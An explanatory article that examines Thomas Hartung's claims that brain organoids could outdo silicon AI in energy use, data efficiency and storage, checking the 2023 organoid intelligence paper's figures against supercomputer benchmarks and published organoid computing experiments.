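# Thomas Hartung's claims comparing organoid intelligence with silicon-based AI

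## Who is Thomas Hartung, and what did he claim about organoids and AI?

Thomas Hartung is a pharmacologist and toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University. His laboratory grows brain organoids, three-dimensional cultures of human brain cells less than a millimetre across. Since 2023 he has been the leading public advocate of using them for computing, an effort he and his colleagues call organoid intelligence, or OI. They argue that computers with living brain tissue as their hardware could learn from less data, store more, and use far less energy than silicon-based AI, which runs on conventional electronic chips.

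### From animal tests to brain tissue

Hartung has spent most of his career looking for ways to replace animal experiments. According to his Lake Como School biography (2026), he directs the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing, which has branches at Johns Hopkins and the University of Konstanz in Germany, and he once headed the European Commission's centre for validating such alternatives.

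Hartung never liked working with animals. He told Mohesenin (2023), in *Exploring the newest alternative to animal testing*, that his early experiments on mice and rats left him needing a large whisky in the evening. During his doctorate he moved to cell models of disease, and the head of the animal facility pointed out that this already counted as an alternative to animal testing. He became interested in brains because toxicologists wanted to know which chemicals might contribute to autism. The animal tests cost $1.4 million per chemical and, in his view, detected nothing. From 2005 his group worked on a set of laboratory tests to replace them. Such tests work best on human brain cells, which healthy people are reluctant to donate.

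Stem cells solved the supply problem. Johns Hopkins's 2023 press release on OI dated Hartung's first organoids to 2012. Hartung told Mohesenin that in 2016 his group became the fourth to produce them and the first to mass-produce a standardised kind, so the earlier date probably refers to first attempts. He presented the results that February at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and his pitch was entirely about drugs and chemicals. "We are not 150-pound rats," he said in the World Economic Forum's *Will human 'mini-brains' replace animal testing?* (2016), adding that balls of human cells often give better information than rodents do. The Scientist's *More Mini Brains* reported that he compared other groups' larger, more elaborate organoids to Ferraris and Maseratis, and his own to Mini Coopers. His were small, plain and all alike, which is what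 a toxicologist wants.

Medicine and toxicology remain central to the programme. In March 2026, OneNeuro's *Johns Hopkins awarded $15M to develop platform to study neurological diseases* (2026) announced federal funding for an organoid intelligence platform led by Lena Smirnova, Hartung's colleague at the centre. The platform is intended for studying diseases such as Alzheimer's and screening for harmful chemicals.

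### How researchers make an organoid

The process begins with a skin sample. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and colleagues in Japan turned mouse skin cells back into stem cells by adding four factors, according to the review *Using Human‐Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Derived Neurons on Microelectrode Arrays*. These induced pluripotent stem cells can multiply and develop into any tissue, much like the cells of an early embryo. The same method worked on adult human cells a year later.

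Researchers then steer the stem cells into becoming neural progenitors, immature cells already committed to forming brain tissue. These produce neurons and the supporting cells around them. On a flat surface the culture would spread out, which Hartung compares to a fried egg. His laboratory keeps it moving on a shaker so that the cells float and gather into balls. After eight weeks each ball measured about 350 micrometres across, according to Popular Science's *Mini brains could help scientists understand how chemicals affect brain*. When the journalist Claire Evans visited the laboratory, Hartung told her that the shaker was the only special thing in the room. She saw specks bobbing in pinkish liquid, the biggest about the size of a sesame seed.

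The cells spontaneously form synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and begin firing. The Hopkins organoids also contain astrocytes, which support neurons, and oligodendrocytes, which wrap the neurons' long fibres in myelin, an insulating layer that speeds up signals. Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) put the share of insulated fibres at about 40 percent, compared with 50 percent in a human brain, in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, the paper that set out the OI programme.

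In other ways an organoid is very unlike a brain. It has no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients must seep in from outside. They reach only about 300 micrometres deep, and cells at the core starve. An organoid also lacks the brain's layout of regions and the long-range circuits that connect them. Because of these differences, many researchers object to the name "mini-brain", though Evans found that almost all of them use it in casual conversation.

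### Input, output and what it would mean to compute

Hartung traces OI to people repeatedly asking him whether these cultures were thinking, or even conscious. He told Hollender (2023), in *My dream is for AI and brain organoids to explore each other's capabilities*, that his usual answer was that they were too tiny and, with no input or output, had nothing to think about. Later he began to wonder what would happen if they had input and output. In his conversation with Mohesenin, he linked this idea to the reactions to his 2016 presentation, and said in mid-2023 that his group had been working on it for three years.

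Researchers mostly use electrodes to send signals to an organoid and record its responses. A neuron signals with a brief change in voltage, which a nearby metal contact can detect. A small pulse of current through the same contact can also make nearby neurons fire. A grid of these contacts is called a microelectrode array. Most arrays are flat and rigid, so they suit flat cultures but touch a spherical organoid only on its underside. *Shell microelectrode arrays (MEAs) for brain organoids* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which Hartung co-wrote, describes a soft shell that instead folds around the organoid, like the electrode caps that doctors use to record brain waves from the scalp. Scientific American reported on a simpler commercial set-up from the Swiss company FinalSpark, which rents out organoids over the internet, each half a millimetre wide and connected to eight electrodes. Researchers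 can also send signals with light or with chemicals such as glutamate, which neurons use to excite one another.

An organoid needs more than electrodes to work as a computer. If the task were the video game Pong, an ordinary computer would translate the ball's position into pulses at certain electrodes, read the neurons' response, and translate it into a movement of the paddle. It would then send back a signal that depended on whether the paddle had hit the ball. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the tissue's activity affects the input it receives next. Nobody would program the cells, so any improvement would have to come from changes in the tissue itself, chiefly in the strength of its synapses.

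The programme's bar for success is modest. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* counts it as learning if an organoid comes to show, and retain, a particular response to a particular pattern of stimulation more often than before. Hartung gave Hollender an equally modest test for OI as a whole. Organoids would only have to learn to play Pong, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs had already reported in flat cultures of neurons.

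### A research programme, and its launch

Hartung's claims about AI first reached a wide public on 28 February 2023, but the campaign behind them began with a workshop that Johns Hopkins held from 22 to 24 February 2022 to found the field of organoid intelligence (OI). *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) describes the workshop in detail. Hartung asked the participants whether they could "grow the next supercomputer in a lab". The meeting led to a Baltimore Declaration, which called on scientists to explore OI and its ethics and raised the possibility of overcoming "significant limitations in silicon-based computing".

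Participants received an early draft of the main paper before the workshop. The scientific publisher Frontiers helped to pay for the event, and its chief executive editor, Fred Fenter, opened it. Fenter said that the paper would be one of the first articles in a new flagship journal, *Frontiers in Science*, which planned to publish editorials, summaries, infographics and a children's version alongside each article. The journal lists the manuscript as received on 11 August 2022, nearly six months after that speech. Hartung was also the founding chief editor of another Frontiers journal, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, which published the workshop report. The publicity was therefore planned from the start, though this does not make the claims wrong, and two outside reviewers assessed the paper before the journal accepted it.

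The paper by Smirnova and colleagues has 21 authors. Smirnova is listed first, the place that in biomedicine usually goes to the person who did most of the work. Hartung is listed last, as the senior author, and is also the corresponding author. Calling the paper his is therefore not quite right, although he became its public voice. On the day of publication he spoke for it in the Johns Hopkins press release, in the Frontiers interview with Hollender, and in Hollender's (2023) press release for Frontiers, *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells*. The paper discloses that Hartung receives a share of the royalties from a Johns Hopkins patent on producing brain organoids, licensed to the company AxoSim, and that he advises the company.

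The paper is a research plan. It reviews what organoids, electrodes and data analysis could do by 2022 and describes the work still ahead, from artificial blood supply to ethics, but it contains no experiment in which an organoid computes anything. It says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet reported a relevant approach that used brain organoids as learning systems. The companion article for young readers, *Brain-Cell Cultures* (2023), says more bluntly that organoids "still cannot perform calculations, learn, memorize, or make decisions".

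### The claims and their units

The comparisons with AI use two kinds of measurement, one of which is speed. Engineers rate supercomputers in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and one exaFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed by running a standard problem on it, but they can only estimate a brain's speed in FLOPS because neurons do not work by decimal arithmetic.

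The other measurement is energy, in joules. Power, in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so energy is power multiplied by time. A device that draws very little power can still use more energy on a job if it takes much longer. A 1,000-watt machine that finishes a job in ten seconds uses 10,000 joules, while a 20-watt machine that takes an hour over the same job uses 72,000.

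With those units in hand, the claims that Hartung and his co-authors made in 2023 are short to state:

- Brains need far less energy than machines. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that a human brain matches the speed of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, on about a millionth of the power, and they say that biological computers could need only a fraction of the energy that silicon does.
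- Brains learn from fewer examples. Hartung's usual illustration is AlphaGo, the AI that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, which trained on more games than a person could play in a lifetime.
- Brains store a great deal in a small space, an estimated 2,500 terabytes each (a terabyte is a trillion bytes).
- Conventional computing and AI are "reaching a ceiling", as Hartung put it in the Johns Hopkins release. To Hollender he explained that manufacturers would soon be unable to fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, into the same space.
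- OI complements AI. The authors say they chose the name to stress this, and Hartung told Hollender of his dream that an AI program and an organoid system might explore each other's capabilities.

### Three different things

The figures for energy, learning and storage all describe the adult human brain, and none came from measuring an organoid. An adult brain has 86 to 100 billion neurons, a blood supply, sensory input from a body, and years of experience.

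The Hopkins organoids Hartung described in 2023 each have about 50,000 cells and are roughly one three-millionth the size of a brain. He told Hollender that OI would need organoids of about 10 million cells, 200 times as many. Even these would each have only about one cell for every 8,600 neurons in a human brain. The plan also includes fine channels to feed the organoids, electrodes all around them and, eventually, connections between many of them.

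The launch material often moves from one of these to another without marking the shift. The clearest example is the Frontiers explainer *Powering up the next generation of biocomputers with brain organoids*, which lists the brain's advantages in learning, energy and storage, then suggests that organoids "may offer similar computational power" because they share key aspects of the brain's function and structure. That is a weak reason. A few thousand transistors cut from one of the Frontier supercomputer's chips would share the chip's materials and basic design but come nowhere near an exaFLOPS. A brain's abilities depend on how many cells it has, how they connect and what they have learned, and a ball of 50,000 cells falls far short on all three.

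Hartung has also made the point more carefully. He told The Daily Beast's *How Human Brain Cells Might Someday Power Computers* that the hope is for OI to achieve "some of the remarkable functionalities of the human brain", including making quick decisions on incomplete information, learning continuously, and using data and energy efficiently. In this version, the brain's figures show what living tissue can do at its best, and experiments would have to show how much of that an organoid could reproduce.

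## Does the brain use a million times less energy than a supercomputer, and would organoids?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and the Frontier supercomputer on about 21 million, roughly a million times as much. This does not show that the brain is a million times more efficient, because efficiency also depends on computing speed, and nobody has measured the brain's. Published estimates of it differ by a factor of 10<sup>16</sup>. Organoids are even harder to compare because they are kept in incubators and depend on equipment that a brain in a body does not need.

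### Where the million comes from

The comparison rests on one table in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*. Frontier ran a standard test at 1.102 exaFLOPS while drawing 21 megawatts. For the brain, the table gives a speed of about 1 exaFLOPS, marked as an estimate, and a power of 10 to 20 watts. Dividing speed by power gives the efficiency of each:

- Frontier: 1.102 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS ÷ 21 × 10<sup>6</sup> watts ≈ 5.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS per watt
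- Brain: 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS ÷ 20 watts = 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS per watt

The brain comes out about 950,000 times as efficient as the supercomputer, or 1.9 million times if it uses only 10 watts. Their speeds are nearly equal, so the ratio of about a million comes almost entirely from dividing the supercomputer's 21 megawatts by the brain's 20 watts.

Smirnova and colleagues concede that the brain and the machine perform "quite different tasks". In a comparison more relevant to AI, they say that computer clusters for training leading machine-learning models typically ran at about a million watts, 50,000 times a brain's power. They reach their larger claim, a ten-billion-fold advantage, by combining power with the number of examples a learner needs.

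A comparison of watts also leaves out how long a job takes. A chip that wrote a page in seconds could use less energy than the brain of a person who needed half an hour.

### How fast is a brain?

Smirnova and colleagues do not show how they arrived at an exaFLOPS for the brain. They cite six sources for the table as a whole, including a review of the brain's energy budget, the manufacturer's press release on Frontier, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplets Enter The Supercomputer Race*, an article about chip design that gives no speed for the brain. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, gives the same figures of an exaFLOPS and 20 watts.

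The table also gives the brain 125 trillion synapses. If each handled one signal a second, and each signal counted as one operation, the brain would run at about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPS. To reach an exaFLOPS, every synapse would have to do 8,000 operations a second. Synapses are complicated and may do this many, but the paper offers no argument that they do.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOPS. They differ partly because people have asked different questions. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain, meaning reproducing its workings in software, would take 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPS, depending on how much detail the software had to include.

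Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked instead how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate this. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. Another scales up from a part that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina. He found 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. He thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed.

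Another method uses the brain's power supply to set an upper limit on how fast it computes. Under Landauer's principle in physics, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature, so 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive. If it is roughly right, estimates of 10<sup>25</sup> and above must describe the computing power needed to simulate a brain in great detail, not the rate at which the brain itself computes.

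The brain's efficiency advantage over Frontier depends on how fast the brain is estimated to compute. The brain is about 950 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS, about ten times at 10<sup>13</sup>, and about 95,000 times at 10<sup>17</sup>. Hartung's figure of a million therefore requires a faster brain than any in Carlsmith's plausible range, though Carlsmith could not rule one out.

Even these figures don't quite fit the comparison, because Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough, not how much the brain does. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that wanted the research, he sorted the possible meanings of a "FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups and found problems with all of them.

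Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, wrote that measuring a nervous system's speed in FLOPS might be "a mismeasurement or simply not comparable". They instead based their comparison on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts, compared with the 12 watts they assume for a real brain. These figures give a ratio of about 225 million, but they report 900 million, and they multiply by a further 30,000 because the simulation runs so slowly.

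This measures the energy needed to copy biology, which may be far higher than the energy needed to do what biology does. A simulation of a pocket calculator that tracked every transistor would also use vastly more energy than the calculator. Stiefel and Coggan reply that any machine as intelligent as a human must carry out the same amount of computation, however it is built. That is the point in dispute, and Carlsmith's lower estimates are based on the opposite assumption.

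Smirnova and colleagues also cite a 2013 simulation in which the world's fourth-largest computer took 40 minutes to model one second of 1 percent of a brain's activity. By simple proportion, modelling a whole brain in real time would take a computer 240,000 times as fast. Even if the 2013 computer had managed only one petaFLOPS (10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS), the faster one would need 240 exaFLOPS, which is hard to reconcile with the one exaFLOPS in their own table.

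In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) still make the million-fold comparison for power, where it is defensible. They add that the brain's efficiency per floating-point operation (FLOP) may stay unknown until somebody defines a biological equivalent of a FLOP, which could be difficult because neurons are analogue.

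The 2023 publicity also presented Frontier as the first computer to overtake the brain, which again depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS, the first was IBM's Roadrunner, which reached 1.026 petaFLOPS in 2008, as Semiconductor Engineering reported. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer from 2020, ran at 442 petaFLOPS, well above an estimate of 10<sup>17</sup>. Even at one exaFLOPS, Frontier may not have been first, because Chinese researchers had already reported 1.3 and 1.7 exaFLOPS from two machines, without outside confirmation. If a brain needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS, no supercomputer has overtaken it yet.

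### Frontier is a poor stand-in for AI

Computers can process information in parallel as well as sequentially, contrary to Smirnova and colleagues, who say that brains can do both but computers can work only sequentially. Each of Frontier's nodes combines one general-purpose processor with four graphics chips, which apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. (The 58 billion transistors that the table lists for Frontier are those of a single graphics chip.) A sounder contrast is that a brain keeps its long-term memory and its computing in the same place, as one of Carlsmith's advisers pointed out, while conventional computers have to move data between the two. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* adds that communication in large computers can take more resources than the operations themselves, so a count of operations misses much of the work.

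Frontier's score comes from LINPACK, a test that times a computer as it solves a large set of linear equations. The test requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Many scientific simulations need that precision, but neural networks work with much less precise numbers, and AI chips gain most of their speed by using 16 bits or fewer.

Frontier's measured speed depends heavily on the test. In June 2026, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) listed Frontier at 1.353 exaFLOPS on LINPACK, after improvements since 2022, and at 11.4 on a test that allows lower precision. On a third test, which resembles the data-heavy work of scientific programs, it reached only 0.014. The fastest result is about 800 times the slowest. Lower-precision arithmetic seems the better match for the brain, since the OI paper itself puts storage at only 4.7 bits per synapse.

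As of November 2026, the fastest supercomputer was LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, at 2.198 exaFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The most efficient was still KAIROS, a much smaller French machine, according to Günsch's *Green500*. The table compares both with a 20-watt brain at two assumed speeds. The low-precision entry for Frontier assumes that it still draws 21 megawatts. The last row uses Nvidia's rating for the H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, which is about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second at up to 700 watts. That wattage excludes cooling and the rest of the computer.

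| Machine | GigaFLOPS per watt | Brain's advantage at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS | Brain's advantage at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2022 (LINPACK) | 52 | 950,000 | 950 |
| LineShine, 2026 (LINPACK) | 52 | 960,000 | 960 |
| KAIROS, 2026 (LINPACK) | 73 | 680,000 | 680 |
| Frontier, 2026 (lower precision) | 540 | 92,000 | 92 |
| Nvidia H100 (16-bit, rated) | 1,400 | 35,000 | 35 |

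The LINPACK ratio barely changed in four years, because LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022 but also draws twice the power, 42.2 megawatts. The ratio changes far more when it is calculated for the arithmetic that AI uses. The brain is more energy-efficient in every row, though on Carlsmith's middle estimate a single H100 would match the brain's speed for 35 times the power.

### What an organoid would draw

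Smirnova and colleagues warn that the power needs of OI are very different from those of a human body, "especially considering the energy footprint of modern cell culture", but they don't estimate those needs. A commentary by two engineers at the University of Pisa, published in the same journal on the same day, gives an estimate. Arti Ahluwalia, the senior of the two, had also edited the OI paper.

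Magliaro and Ahluwalia (2023), in *To brain or not to brain organoids*, estimated the energy use of organoids from that of cultivated meat, which also needs incubators, nutrient liquid and pumps. Growing a kilogram of cultivated meat for 30 days takes about 200 megajoules. At that rate, an organoid weighing 0.4 milligrams would need 80 joules over the same period, or about 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> watts. The same weight of living brain tissue uses about 6 × 10<sup>-6</sup> watts, a fifth as much.

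On these figures, organoids weighing as much as a brain would use about 100 watts, five times what a brain uses but about 200,000 times less than Frontier. Magliaro and Ahluwalia accept that this part of the calculation favours organoids.

The estimate probably understates how much energy organoids would use. It comes from a study of commercial-scale meat production as projected for 2030, and a university laboratory with a few dishes in an incubator is unlikely to be as energy-efficient. The 30 days also cover only an organoid's working life. If it first needed eight weeks to grow, at the same rate of energy use, the total would almost triple, to about fifteen times what living brain tissue uses. When the organoids died, researchers would have to grow and train replacements.

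An example in the OI paper makes the gap look wider. Smirnova and colleagues say a zebrafish larva hunts prey and avoids predators on 0.1 microwatts, citing a 1971 study of swimming trout. If that figure is right, keeping one organoid alive takes about 300 times as much power as the whole larva uses.

Electronics add much more. A Neuropixels probe, a fine needle that records from many neurons at once, uses 36.5 milliwatts. Magliaro and Ahluwalia put this at around a tenth of what recording from a high-density electrode array requires, which implies about 0.37 watts for each organoid, or some 12,000 times the power needed to keep it alive. The total is almost a million watts per kilogram. A brain's weight of organoids, more than three million of them, would therefore draw about 1.2 megawatts, which is 60,000 times a brain's power and about a seventeenth of Frontier's.

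One of Magliaro and Ahluwalia's key points is that using organoids may take more power than the most powerful computers. Their figures for a brain's weight of tissue do not quite reach that level. They say the computers needed to store and analyse the recordings would add to the total, but do not estimate by how much.

The estimate could also be too high, because it gives every organoid its own electrode array, and the electronics need not grow in proportion to the tissue. If one array could serve an organoid with 200 times as many cells, the size Hartung wants, the electronics for a brain's weight of tissue would draw about 6 kilowatts. But each electrode would then have to cover 200 times as many cells, and a computer that can read only a small part of its own activity may waste most of it. Measurements on working systems such as those of Cortical Labs and FinalSpark would be a better guide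 than these projections if they included the incubator, pumps and computers as well as the cells.

All of these figures measure only energy use, but efficiency is work divided by energy. Magliaro and Ahluwalia point out that nobody had yet quantified an organoid's calculation speed or its real storage capacity. They also see no way yet to test whether millions of organoids running side by side would work like one brain, as matching a brain by weight assumes. They would rather map an organoid's wiring and reproduce it in electronics, which need no sterile room and last longer.

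### Is silicon reaching a ceiling?

Hartung's case for a new kind of hardware also depends on the transistor limit he described to Hollender. The OI paper also argues that large companies were beginning to reach the limits of machine learning and that its growing energy use was unsustainable. For the first claim, Smirnova and colleagues cite a 2019 Wired article in which Facebook's head of AI predicted that the field would soon "hit the wall".

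The hardware argument has some merit. John Shalf of Berkeley Lab says supercomputers used to become 1,000 times more powerful every 11 years, but the gain has since fallen to fivefold or less per decade. The efficiency figures are consistent with this slowdown, since KAIROS does only about 40 percent more LINPACK arithmetic per watt than Frontier did in 2022.

But the number of transistors that fit on one piece of silicon does not cap a computer's performance, because manufacturers can join several pieces in one package. The OI paper cites a Semiconductor Engineering article on this subject. Frontier's graphics chips already combine two pieces, and Intel's equivalent for another supercomputer combines 47, with more than 100 billion transistors in total. Heat is the harder problem, and a packaging engineer told the magazine that power was "not going down" even as voltages fell.

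AI companies have also bought more chips. The November 2026 ranking of supercomputers had only 27 newcomers among its 500 machines, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes this to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the ranking, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has installed AI computing power equal to more than 15 million H100 chips, and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

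AI's abilities have kept rising along with the hardware, without hitting the wall described in the OI paper, which took the idea from Wired. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tracks the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR found it doubling about every 3.6 months.

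Hartung's worry about energy has held up better. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or the power of about 2,600 Frontier supercomputers, though AI accounts for only part of it. This demand is a good reason for engineers to look for more efficient hardware, but so far companies have been able to make progress by using more electricity.

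## Do brains and organoids learn from less data and store more?

People often learn from far fewer examples than machines do, but the 2023 paper's claim of a million-fold advantage is based on a visual puzzle that software has since learned to solve. Organoids have yet to show the same advantage. In the main experiments so far, software did some or all of the learning, and mouse organoids that had learned to balance a virtual pole lost the skill during a 45-minute rest. The brain's storage is also smaller than the 2,500 terabytes claimed in the paper, whose own table implies about 73 terabytes.

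### Ten examples or ten million?

In a same-versus-different task, the learner sees pictures of shapes and has to work out that the answer depends on whether the shapes match. According to *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, people learn this from about 10 examples and honeybees from about 100, while machines failed with a million in 2011 and with ten million in 2018. The claim that people are a million times as data-efficient comes from dividing ten million by ten.

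The machines never learned the task, so the ratio does not compare two successful learners. The 2018 paper, by Kim, Ricci and Serre, was also about feedforward networks, a kind of software that passes information in only one direction. A network that received each shape separately learned the task easily. The source cited for the figure of ten examples for people seems to be a mistake. Judging by the order of the reference list, it is a paper about a compact language-processing program.

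Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later found that a standard network could solve such puzzles if it had first trained on everyday photographs. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, got pre-trained networks to apply the idea of same and different to kinds of shapes they had never seen. Both teams still used thousands of puzzle pictures, so people needed far less data, but by a factor nearer a thousand than a million.

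*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, without further training. The model had already trained on hundreds of billions of words, but an adult who solves a shape puzzle has also had decades of practice at seeing, with a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A fair comparison of how much data each needs would include this head start for both or for neither.

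An organoid has little of that head start. Its cells carry human genes, but it has no senses, no experience and few of a brain's circuits. The honeybee supports Hartung's side better. Its brain has only about a million neurons, a tenth of the number of cells he wants in an organoid, so data efficiency does not require a large brain. But a bee's neurons form circuits that evolved for finding flowers.

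The launch publicity also listed telling a dog from a cat as something brains do better. But in a public contest that ended in 2014, the winning program was already right about 99 percent of the time, with 25,000 labelled photographs to learn from. A child needs far fewer, so the example supports the claim that brains learn from less data, but not that they do the task better.

### AlphaGo and the ten-billion-fold claim

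AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games. Smirnova and colleagues say that a person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play as many, which implies about two hours per game. Someone who kept up that schedule for 20 years would play about 18,000 games, so by this count a person learns Go from about a ninth as many games as AlphaGo did.

The count leaves out most of AlphaGo's practice, because the program also learned from millions of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind unveiled in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. So a machine does not need human data to master Go, but it does need a lot of practice. AlphaGo Zero played about 270 times as many games as the person with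 20 years' experience, who also had help from teachers and books that pass on what other players learned over centuries.

The energy figures are much closer. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo's training used 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules, from 50 graphics chips running for four weeks, and compare this with a decade of an active adult's metabolism. But a top player may need two decades, in which a 100-watt body uses about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules. A 20-watt brain would use 2.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> joules just in playing the 160,000 games. AlphaGo kept its total down by working fast, at an average of 15 seconds of training per human game instead of two hours. (The person would learn much besides Go in those years, and the estimate for AlphaGo leaves out the engineers' earlier experiments.)

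The paper nevertheless says that a machine needs 10<sup>10</sup> times as much energy as a person to learn a new task, if both take the same time over each example. The reasoning is:

Energy to learn = power × number of examples × time per example

Smirnova and colleagues do not show how they calculated their published figure of 10<sup>10</sup>. Their two headline ratios, a million for power and a million for data, would multiply to 10<sup>12</sup>. The same passage also gives 10<sup>6</sup> watts for a computer cluster and 100 watts for a whole adult. That power ratio is 10<sup>4</sup>, and multiplying it by the data ratio of 10<sup>6</sup> gives 10<sup>10</sup>. This is a reconstruction, but no other pair of wattages in the passage fits as well.

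The ten-billion-fold difference in energy depends mostly on the assumption of equal time. Suppose that a 300-watt chip processes 1,000 pictures a second and that a 100-watt person spends ten seconds on each. The chip would use 3 million joules to process ten million pictures, and the person would use 10,000 joules to study ten. The chip would then use only 300 times as much energy. The problem is clearer with AlphaGo. If its training had taken 10<sup>10</sup> times as much energy as a person's, the person would have learned Go on 4 joules, which a brain uses in a fifth of a second.

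### What have living cultures learned?

A biocomputer can learn in the tissue, as synapses change, or in the software that interprets the tissue's signals. Only learning in the tissue could give an organoid the brain's data efficiency, but this kind of learning is hard to produce. Engineers usually train artificial networks by backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to its share of the error. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* acknowledges that backpropagation would be impossible in an organoid. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, say only that the adaptability of living neurons "may" reduce the need for large datasets.

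Alam El Din and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reported in 2025 that electrical stimulation could strengthen connections in their organoids. This is a building block of learning, but the organoids did not learn a task, and other groups have gone further.

In the Braille experiment of October 2026, all the learning took place in software. For *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) slid a touch sensor over the 26 letters and turned each of 1,300 recordings into pulses at an organoid's eight electrodes. They counted the nerve signals that followed and trained a standard classification program to identify the letter from those counts. The program's accuracy averaged 61 percent with one organoid and reached 83 percent with three, compared with about 4 percent for guessing.

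They then removed the organoids and ran the same program directly on the pulse settings, and it scored 82 percent. A single organoid therefore lost information, and three together roughly preserved it, probably in part because the program had 24 spike counts to work with instead of eight. Liu and colleagues stress that the three-organoid system coped better with noise, scoring 68 to 83 percent against 55 to 67 percent without organoids. But they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the result shows that extra readings help, not that tissue can clean up a noisy signal. They describe the work as a study of encoding and decoding rather than a direct test of learning, so the publisher's headline, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), somewhat overstates it.

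Brainoware, a 2023 system that combines organoid and silicon, uses reservoir computing, in which a network transforms the input and engineers train only a simple readout. Its network was a human brain organoid, and Feng Guo of Indiana University, who led the work, describes the readout as ordinary silicon hardware. Tissue specialists in Ohio supplied the organoids, which take them one to three months to grow, according to Cincinnati Children's *Brain Organoids Power New Wave of Computer Science Innovation* (2023).

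Freethink's *Cyborg computer combining AI and human brain cells really works* reported that the task was to identify which of eight Japanese speakers had said a vowel, using 240 recordings. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* says accuracy rose from about 51 percent to 78 percent after training. The team may have refitted the readout at each stage, as is usual in reservoir computing. If so, the readout could reach 51 percent with an untrained organoid, and changes in the tissue would account for most of the 27-point gain.

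Another review, *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, reports that Brainoware needed fewer data points than an artificial neural network to reach similar accuracy on the speech task, but gives no numbers. It also reports a 90 percent reduction in training time on a second task, predicting a chaotic equation. The organoid scored 0.82 after four rounds of training, while a conventional network with a built-in memory scored 0.89 after 50. But each round normally goes through the same data again, so fewer rounds do not mean fewer examples. The best score in the comparison, 0.94, came from an echo state network, which is reservoir computing done entirely in software.

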